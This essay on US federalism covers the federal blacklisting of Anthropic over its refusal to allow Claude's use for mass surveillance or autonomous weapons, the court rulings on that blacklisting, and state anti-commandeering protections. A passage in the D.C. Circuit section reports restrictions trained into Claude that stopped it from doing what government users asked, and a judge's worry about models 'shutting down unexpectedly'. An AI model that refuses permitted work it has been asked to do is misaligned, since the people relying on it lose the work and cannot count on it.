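# Can US states protect AI vendors from federal pressure over safety commitments?

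## How states and Washington share power over AI vendors

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Washington then labelled the company a risk to national security and told every federal agency to stop using its products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). California kept buying Claude, and a June agreement lets every state agency, city and county in California have it at half price, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026).

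Anthropic's two limits are safety commitments, which are limits that an AI vendor sets, by published policy or by contract, on how its models are built or used. The US Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states. That division, along with money and incentives, affects whether a state or city can protect a vendor that keeps a safety commitment against the federal government's wishes.

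The Constitution gives the federal side a strong starting position. Congress has the power to raise armies, the president is their commander in chief, and no state has a part in deciding how they fight. On the federal view, an elected government, not a supplier, decides how its soldiers use lawful tools. Anthropic accepts much of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The dispute is over what Washington may do to a supplier that declines to sell on its terms, and how much a state can limit the harm to that supplier.

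### The Supremacy Clause and the Tenth Amendment

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow them even when state law conflicts. The Constitution Annotated's *Article VI* (2022), part of Congress's official commentary, traces the clause to defects in the Articles of Confederation, which governed the country from 1781 to 1789. During those years, a federal statute did not bind state courts until their state passed a law to implement it, and it was unclear whether the 1783 peace treaty with Britain overrode state laws that hindered British creditors.

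Under the doctrine of preemption, valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it. Congress can expressly preempt state law in a statute. A court can also infer preemption because federal regulation fills the whole field, because nobody could obey both laws, or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer by Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, explains that courts look for Congress's purpose in all of these cases. A federal official's dislike of a state law is therefore not enough to displace it.

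Under a related rule, intergovernmental immunity, states may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors, even if Congress has passed no statute on the matter. For example, California could not fine the Department of War for blacklisting a Californian company. The rule goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing the national bank.

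The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states. It protects states less than its wording suggests. James Madison read it as allowing Congress to use the powers the Constitution gives it even when that interferes with state laws, and in 1941 the Supreme Court called the amendment a truism. In 1976 the Court used it to protect the core operations of state governments from federal regulation, but overruled that decision in 1985.

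The anti-commandeering rule, which still stands, bars the federal government from ordering states to pass laws or carry out federal programmes. The Supreme Court applied it to state legislatures in *New York v. United States* (1992) and extended it to state and local officers in *Printz v. United States* (1997). The Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022) also covers *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), which distinguished this rule from preemption by holding that a federal law preempts state law only if it regulates private actors and not the states themselves. Congress could therefore, within the limits of the Bill of Rights, regulate what AI vendors' contracts may contain and override a contrary California law, but it could not order California's legislature to enact the same rule.

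The Constitution does not mention cities. A city gets its powers from its state, which can narrow them or take them back. But a city has the same protection against Washington as its state. In *Printz*, local sheriffs successfully challenged a federal gun law that ordered them to run background checks on handgun buyers. According to FindLaw's summary of the 5–4 ruling, Congress cannot compel such officers to administer a federal programme. Los Angeles can buy Claude, or decline to lend its staff to a federal programme aimed at an AI company, as long as California allows it. A city whose state government sided with Washington would have far less freedom, because the state legislature could order it to cooperate.

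### Statutes, rules, orders and contracts

Federal officials act on vendors and states through several kinds of instrument, which vary widely in legal force. A statute has the most force. If it is within Congress's constitutional powers, it overrides conflicting state law, and only Congress or a court can undo it.

An agency rule, which fills in the details of a statute, can also displace state law. But the Supreme Court has held that an agency has no power to act, let alone to override a state, "unless and until Congress confers power upon it", a passage quoted in *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), a guide from the workers' rights group Better Balance. Some scholars would give agencies less power than that. David Rubenstein's 2015 article *The Paradox of Administrative Preemption*, which is on a Georgetown Law reading list, concludes that administrative action does not count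 as supreme law at all. Courts have not adopted this view and continue to treat valid regulations as able to preempt state law.

An executive order is a written directive from the president. It has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, as Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021), another Congressional Research Service report. A later president can also easily reverse it. President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not legally have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama changed the policy again in January 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. A company that changes its policies to suit one president's order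 may have to change them again for the next president.

President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws shows how little such an order can do alone. In it, he directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge in court any state law imposing more than a minimal burden, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it found problematic, and threatened to restrict some federal grants to states with AI laws. The order itself struck down no laws. The administration separately urged Congress to preempt state AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), but Congress had not done so as of that June 2026 report.

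A contract decision has the narrowest reach. When the Department of War drops one AI vendor for another, it acts as a customer, and no state can force the federal government to buy from a particular vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the department on most of the case but still called it "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

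A supply-chain risk designation is a federal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it shuts the supplier out of some or all federal procurement. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, contrasted the designation of Anthropic with the department's milder option of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. A designation must be based on a statute, so a court can check whether the facts meet the statute's requirements. But it governs only federal purchasing, which left room for the order that California's governor signed in March 2026. Newsday reported that under the order, the state will review any such designation and decide for itself whether to do business with the company.

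### Forms of pressure and forms of protection

Federal pressure is any federal act that raises the cost of keeping a safety commitment. It takes four main forms:

- Ending a contract. Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years from the department in July 2025. In 2026 the department cancelled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).
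- Barring other contractors from using the vendor. This can cost far more than the original contract, because the vendor loses customers who had no complaint about it. Anthropic gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations running to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.
- Suing. The government can sue the vendor, or it can sue a state whose law supports the vendor's commitment, which is the job of the attorney general's task force.
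- Compelling supply. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other business. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that the department might invoke it to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

Washington can also pressure the state instead of the vendor through conditional spending, which is federal money that a state receives only if it accepts the terms.

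State protection is any state or local act that lowers the cost of a safety commitment or makes the commitment harder to abandon. States have four main ways of providing it:

- Buying. A state that buys software is a market participant, a buyer or seller and not a regulator, and this frees it from some constitutional limits. California already uses Claude to scan and patch state computer code, to shorten waits at its motor vehicle department and to handle internal work at its Medicaid agency.
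- Legislating. California and New York require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to write protocols against catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed a bill that would add an independent auditor to check whether developers comply with their own policies.
- Litigating. A state can sue the federal government if it can show an injury of its own, or it can file a brief in the vendor's case. The record is not encouraging. SCOCAblog's *Applying the Youngstown three scenario model to federalism conflicts* finds that states have had limited success with federalism arguments against the federal executive, partly because courts often sidestep them.
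- Refusing to help. The anti-commandeering rule makes this lawful, and it costs a state little. How much it hinders Washington depends on how much Washington needs the state's officers, and the Department of War needs nobody in Sacramento to cancel a contract.

### Revenue, legal right and commitment

A state that wants to help an AI vendor might try to protect the vendor's revenue, its legal right to keep a safety commitment, or the commitment itself. People tend to treat these as one goal, but a measure that protects one may not protect the others.

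States can most easily help with revenue, since every purchase replaces some of what the vendor lost. They have little control over the vendor's legal right to keep its commitment. That right comes from the First Amendment, the guarantee of due process and the statutes that limit what federal buyers may do to a supplier, and federal courts make the final decisions on all of these. Those courts do not yet agree about Anthropic. The California district court held one designation of the company as a supply chain risk unlawful in August 2026, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel one by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

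The commitment is harder to protect than either, because the vendor wrote it and can change it. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its restrictions on the department's use of Claude before it refused to drop the last two. Those two were purely contractual. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. Even if a state kept a vendor in business, the vendor could still give up its restrictions in the next negotiation.

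A state could try to keep a vendor from dropping a safety commitment under federal pressure by making the commitment binding in law. But the vendor would then lose the option of settling with Washington, so the law might make the standoff worse for the company the state meant to help.

### Legal durability and strategic effect

Any of these measures, state or federal, can be judged on its legal durability (whether it would survive in court) and its strategic effect (whether it changes what vendors or Washington do).

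A federal measure that judges eventually strike down can still put considerable pressure on the vendor, and on other vendors who are watching, while the case is in court. Anthropic went to court in March 2026, and in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing while the case continued. In October the company was still asking that court to rehear the case.

Trump's order on state AI laws had little visible effect in its first six months. By June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. The number of bills is weak evidence, though, because it doesn't show how many bills legislators softened or never filed for fear of losing a grant.

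By contrast, California's purchase of Claude probably carries little legal risk, because a state can choose its software about as freely as the defence department can. It is much less clear that half-price subscriptions for state employees would sway a company facing the loss of the defence market, or a department that can choose other vendors.

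## The federal blacklisting of Anthropic and the court rulings on it

For about two years, the Department of War did not object to Anthropic's safety commitments. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the department's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. The agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, throughout this time, the usage policy for the department's work contained the two limits that Anthropic later refused to drop. One barred lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude itself would choose a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike.

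### From contract to blacklisting

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to every vendor by ordering officials to write an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services.

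Amodei explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, why Anthropic would not give up its last two restrictions. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also worried that AI made it possible to surveil Americans in ways existing law did not address. He offered several times to help the department move to another vendor.

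Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act instead. Invoking the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with designating it a danger. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat to invoke the act by the deadline. Hegseth never invoked it, so neither court had to decide whether he could have.

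Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Department of War and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would bar military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as payroll.

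On March 3 Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The Treasury, the State Department and several other civilian agencies had already started to cut off Claude based on the president's post.

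### The two designation statutes

The older of the two statutes is 10 U.S.C. § 3252 ("section 3252"), which grew out of concern in the Senate in 2010 that suppliers in a global industry could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, codified at 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (the "2018 act"). The two overlap considerably, but some small differences in wording mattered.

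| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of War | The head of a federal agency |
| Risk it covers | "An adversary" may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function into, or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
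| Notice to the supplier | None required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Notice to Congress | Must discuss the less intrusive measures considered | Not at issue in the Anthropic case |
| Purchases it reaches | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command of forces or weapons, and items bought to go into them | Information technology that the agency buys or that contractors use in work for it |
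| Whom it binds | The department's buyers, and contractors and subcontractors supplying those systems | The agency's buyers, and contractors and subcontractors on its work |
| Where to challenge it | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Neither statute gives a federal official any power over what a state buys with its own money, or over private business unconnected to federal work. The regulations under section 3252 do not even cover equipment that a defence contractor acquires incidentally to its contract. A state body could still be bound by an exclusion if it became a contractor. For example, a public university doing research for the Department of War would presumably have to keep Claude out of that research, but not out of unrelated work such as admissions.

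No company before Anthropic had been publicly designated under section 3252, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Courts therefore had almost no precedent to rely on when Anthropic challenged its designation.

### Judge Lin's rulings in California

Anthropic sued in the Northern District of California on March 9, challenging the president's directive, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. It challenged the other designation, made under the 2018 act, in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress requires all such challenges to be filed there.

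On March 26 Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped the government from carrying out any of the three measures while the case continued and restored Anthropic to its position before the president's post. The order did not require the department to use Claude, and the department could still switch to other AI providers by lawful means. Lin wrote, in a line quoted by the Cato Institute, that the underlying questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation".

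On August 27 she granted Anthropic summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial, on four of its five claims.

Anthropic's claim with the widest implications was that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to show that it would have done the same anyway. Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post, and Michael had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo justifying the designation. She also pointed out that nobody in the department had recorded any supply-chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public,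 although the two restrictions had been in place for two years. At the July 30 hearing, which Parloff (2026) covered live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, she asked whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

On due process, Lin held that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first telling it why or letting it respond. An earlier warning could have made a practical difference because Anthropic had an answer to the main fear in Michael's memo, that it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

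The third successful claim was under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency actions that are unlawful or poorly reasoned. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors and did not try to defend it. Lin held that the designation was also unlawful, because section 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary, and a supplier that argues openly about contract terms is not an adversary. The department had also broken its own rules. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He finished his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision it was supposed to justify. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss any milder measures.

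Anthropic's fourth claim was that agencies had imposed sanctions without legal authority. It won this claim against nine agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of War. It lost against others, such as NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

Anthropic lost entirely on its separation-of-powers claim that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that it had cited the relevant procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that the president lacked constitutional authority. The loss matters because her judgment stops agencies only from carrying out this particular ban, on the grounds that it was retaliatory and imposed without due process. A president who banned a vendor for better-documented reasons, after giving it a chance to respond,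 would have a much stronger case.

Her ruling also barely limits the department's power as a customer. Lin noted that because the department has broad freedom to choose contractors, it could quietly enforce Hegseth's order by not hiring firms that kept working with Anthropic. She gave this as a reason to take the order seriously, but it also shows that such pressure would be hard to police.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

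The three judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 they refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while they considered the case. In an order quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the department obtained vital AI technology during an active military conflict.

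On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the government in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, rested on three facts. First, Anthropic trains Claude with restrictions against certain tasks. Second, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Third, a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

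The majority ruled that such a risk counts under the 2018 act even if the supplier means no harm. It read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it, neither of which requires a bad motive. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group.

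Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She concluded from the text and the legislative history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert government systems. She also objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor poses a certainty of manipulation as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. A company could then become a supply-chain risk just by being prepared to enforce its terms of service.

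The wording offers some support to each side. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, and judges often read a general word in light of the words around it. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list, and a person can "extract data" without ill will. Congress also wrote "any person" where section 3252 has "an adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's account of the threats it had in mind contradicts the majority's reliance on dictionaries. Frazier may well be right about what Congress expected, but judges disagree about how much weight to give such evidence when the text can support a broader meaning.

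The majority also rejected both constitutional claims. It found no due process violation because the department promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then gave the company a fair opportunity to contest them.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Its main evidence was the timeline, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) sets out. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a large contract in 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. The majority regarded the insults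 in Hegseth's post as incidental to what was basically a contract dispute. Henderson did not reach the constitutional questions because she thought the statute settled the case.

### How far the courts disagree

The two rulings conflict less than they might seem to, because the statutes are worded differently. A company could fall outside section 3252 because it is not an adversary trying to subvert a system, yet still fall within the 2018 act because it is a "person" who may "manipulate" a product. If both readings stand, the government can't use section 3252 against such a company but can still use the 2018 act, which is broader.

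The two rulings are much harder to reconcile on retaliation. Both courts looked at the same weeks and the same posts. The D.C. Circuit pointed to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term as what changed just before the department acted. Lin asked why that refusal led to a public blacklisting instead of an ordinary end to the relationship, and concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The courts were also judging different measures. Lin was considering a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, both of which went far beyond military systems, while the D.C. Circuit was considering one department's decision about its own supply chain. A contract dispute explains the broader measures less well.

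They also described the operational risk differently. The majority gave weight to restrictions trained into Claude, which could lead a model to refuse a task in the field without any action by Anthropic. Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model therefore does not fully answer the majority's concern. But the refusals look less alarming in the record before Lin. The one she examined, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The dispute over the overseas operation began with a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department before the blacklisting that the company did not object to that use. The two limits were contractual terms, not controls built into the model.

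### The government's best argument and Anthropic's best reply

The government's strongest argument is that elected leaders, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can hold a president to account for those decisions, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If a supplier can embed its product in military systems and then choose which lawful operations the product may support, it takes over part of the government's decision. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank, made this argument in the only outside brief filed for the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer said a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

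The department cannot inspect a large AI model the way it would inspect a truck, so it has to rely partly on the people who trained it. It also buys from contractors who may have built Claude into their own products, and a designation removes those copies while cancelling its direct contract with Anthropic does not. The government so had a real reason to want something broader than a cancellation, although Lin found that Michael never gave this reason in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules already offered ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

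Anthropic's best reply is that it never claimed the power to stop an operation. It declined to sell a product for two uses, said so openly, and offered to help the department switch to another vendor. The department tests each new model before deploying it and decides when to install it. If it finds Claude too restricted, it can buy a model without those restrictions, and Hegseth had said that other vendors were available. On this view, the government already had everything it needed to keep control of military decisions, and the blacklisting mainly increased the penalty for refusing. The government's later behaviour supports this reply. After the designation, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, and news reports cited by Lin indicated that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

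The government has a strong case for insisting on its own terms and dropping a vendor that rejects them. That case gets weaker the further its measures reach beyond systems that soldiers depend on. Democratic control of the armed forces doesn't require the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude, or a military boot supplier to change its payroll software.

Outside groups overwhelmingly supported Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit listed 15 briefs on the company's side, including one from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, one from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and others, and one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed another in their personal capacities. The court's list names no states. The number of briefs is weak evidence of who is right,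 but the industry briefs contain evidence of the blacklisting's effects. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" and did not know what to do about products that Claude had already helped to build. Industry Trade Associations (2026) also backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### Rehearing and appeal

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the majority had given the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic also pointed to the ruling's conflict with Lin's decision.

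The petition was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case without reversing the ruling. The designation under the 2018 act stands until the court acts.

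The government had appealed Lin's March injunction on April 2 to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit's decision does not bind the Ninth Circuit, but it gives the government a detailed opinion to cite there, especially on retaliation.

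### What remains for a state to protect against

The rulings leave Anthropic shut out of the Department of War's supply chain, and other companies cannot use Claude in their work for the department. No state can reverse that, but a state can try to limit the damage outside those contracts. That damage depends less on the rulings themselves than on how companies respond to them.

Before Lin's injunction, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department. The company made this estimate for its own lawsuit,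 and the injunction prevented the estimate from being tested. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but Lin gave them little weight because the injunction was already protecting the company by then.

The September ruling brought some of the same caution back. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. The 2018 act does not require contractors to go that far, but a company that earns most of its money from the Pentagon may decide that separating its military work from everything else is not worth the trouble. A state can do little to change that decision, though it can be an Anthropic customer itself, as California has been.

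The ruling creates a new risk for other vendors. On the majority's reading, the head of any federal agency covered by the 2018 act could try to exclude a supplier whose usage restrictions the agency considers dangerous, even if the supplier has been open about them and has no hostile intent. The agency would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that nothing milder was reasonably available, but the majority's deference to the Department of War suggests that courts may not enforce these requirements very strictly in military cases. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that companies may also become more careful about airing disputes with the department. This may be a bigger problem than Anthropic's lost sales for a state that wants vendors to keep safety commitments, because a vendor that quietly accepts "all lawful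 uses" at the start would not need protection or appear in a court record.

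## What Washington cannot order a state to do

The two statutes that the Department of War used against Anthropic cover only federal purchasing. Congress would have to pass a new law to make California stop buying Claude, and the anti-commandeering rule limits how it could write that law. The three Supreme Court decisions behind the rule concerned radioactive waste, handguns and sports betting, so applying it to a boycott of an AI vendor takes some guesswork.

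### How the Supreme Court built the rule

In 1985, when only three states had disposal sites for low-level radioactive waste, Congress passed a law to make every state arrange for the disposal of its own. The law offered money to states that met a series of deadlines. It also let the states with sites charge extra for waste from states that fell behind, and eventually turn that waste away. A state that still had no arrangement by the final deadline had to take ownership of the waste produced inside its borders if the producers asked, and was liable to them if it delayed.

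Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion in *New York v. United States* (1992) upheld the payments and the limits on access but struck down the last provision, which required states to take ownership of the waste unless they regulated it as Congress instructed. Congress had no power to order either one, so it could not make states choose between them.

O'Connor's reasons were partly historical. The delegates who wrote the Constitution considered a plan under which Congress would keep acting through the states, but chose a Congress that makes laws directly for individuals. She was also concerned that if Congress makes a state do its regulating, voters may punish state officials for a decision that federal officials made. She rejected the government's argument that a sufficiently important federal interest could justify an order to the states. This matters for AI because Washington would almost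 certainly defend an order about AI vendors on grounds of national security.

In *Printz v. United States* (1997), a case about background checks on handgun buyers, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not compel local officers to carry out a federal program, even temporarily or for routine work that involved no policymaking. Justice O'Connor wrote separately that officers could still volunteer, and that Congress could offer states a contract to do the checks.

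The third case began with a federal law that made it unlawful for a state to "authorize" sports betting. New Jersey legalised betting at casinos and racetracks in 2012 and lost in court. In 2014 it repealed parts of its own ban instead, and lost again in the lower courts. The federal government and the sports leagues argued that the earlier cases concerned orders to act, while this law only told states what not to do. The Supreme Court called that distinction "empty" in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). Seven justices agreed that Congress cannot order a state legislature either to act or to refrain from acting. Justice Samuel Alito compared the law to posting federal officers in state legislatures with the authority to stop votes on offending bills.

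Alito gave three reasons for keeping the rule. It divides power in a way that protects individual liberty, lets voters see which government is responsible for a regulation, and makes Congress pay for its own programmes. The betting law illustrated the third reason. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the law would cost the federal government nothing, since it relied on the states' own bans.

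*Murphy* also set out two requirements for a federal law to displace state law. Congress must be using a power the Constitution gives it, and the provision must be "best read" as regulating private actors, not states. The betting law failed the second requirement because it bound only the state. It neither gave anyone a federal right to run a sportsbook nor prohibited anyone from running one.

The phrasing of a law does not settle how a court will read it. Alito's example was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from enforcing laws relating to an airline's rates, routes or services. Although worded like an order to states, the provision was valid because its effect was to give airlines a right to set their own fares and routes, subject only to federal rules.

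### Laws that treat states like everyone else

The rule does not excuse a state from federal laws that apply to states and private parties alike. In the 1990s many state motor vehicle departments were selling drivers' names, addresses and other personal details. Wisconsin's made about $8 million a year this way. Congress restricted both the sales and private buyers' use of the data in 1994. South Carolina objected that its employees would have to learn and apply the new rules, and that the state could face penalties of up to $5,000 a day.

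In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which restricts states from disclosing drivers' personal information. Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed that the law would take up state employees' time, but reasoned that it regulated states as "the owners of databases" and did not require them to regulate their citizens or help enforce federal law against them. South Carolina also argued that Congress may regulate states only through laws that cover private parties too. The Court did not decide this, because the law did cover private parties.

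*Haaland v. Brackeen* made it harder for a state to escape such laws. Texas and several families challenged the Indian Child Welfare Act, which restricts the removal of Native American children from their families. One provision requires anyone seeking an involuntary foster placement to show the court that "active efforts" were made to keep the family together. Texas argued that this was in effect an order to state agencies, because they bring most of the cases. It also argued that *Condon* should apply only to commercial activity, which a state can give up, unlike protecting children.

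In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), Justice Amy Coney Barrett rejected Texas's commandeering claim. Private agencies and relatives also bring the kinds of cases the law covers, and Texas had no evidence that their number was negligible. She described a commandeering claim as "a heavy lift" if the law's text covers private parties as well as states. She also upheld a requirement that state courts keep certain records and send them to the federal government. State courts are a special case, though, because the Supremacy Clause expressly requires state judges to follow federal law.

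### Four hypothetical statutes

If Congress wanted the states to join in blacklisting an AI vendor, it could try several kinds of statute. These would differ more in how likely they are to survive a court challenge than in their effects.

**No state or local government may buy AI services from a designated vendor.** Courts would probably strike down this law because it applies only to governments, and *Murphy* treats a federal ban on state action the same way as a federal command to act. The federal government could reasonably argue that the law doesn't ask states to regulate anyone and only regulates them as customers, much as *Condon* let Congress regulate them as owners of databases. But private companies could still buy from the same vendor, and *Murphy* described barring states from business that private parties may do as unusual and hard to justify. That remark isn't a holding, since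 it came in a discussion of which parts of the betting law could survive on their own, and *Condon* left open whether Congress may regulate states without also regulating private parties.

Congress could ban everyone, public or private, from buying from the vendor, and a commandeering challenge to that law would very likely fail. But the ban would also take Claude away from hospitals, banks and software companies across the country, and Congress would have to answer to them for it.

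**No designated vendor may sell AI services to any government.** California would lose Claude under this law, as it would under the first, but this version would probably survive a commandeering challenge. It regulates a private company, federal officials would enforce it against that company, and Congress's power over interstate commerce clearly covers selling software across state lines. California could object that the law's real purpose is to control what states buy, but the *Murphy* test depends on whom a law regulates, and a state would break no federal rule by asking to buy. The vendor could bring more serious challenges. It could argue that the law punished its speech or, if Congress named the company, that the law was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular party without a trial.

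A federal law that said only "No state may regulate the development of AI" would closely resemble the betting law, because it would be an order to legislatures. Congress could considerably improve the law's chances in court by providing that a developer may train and release models subject only to federal requirements. A court could then treat it like the airline law, as giving developers a right. A court might even read the bare version that way, since freedom from state rules would give developers something that New Jersey's casinos never got from the betting law. I expect a carefully drafted version would be upheld, but a careless one would be at serious risk of being struck down.

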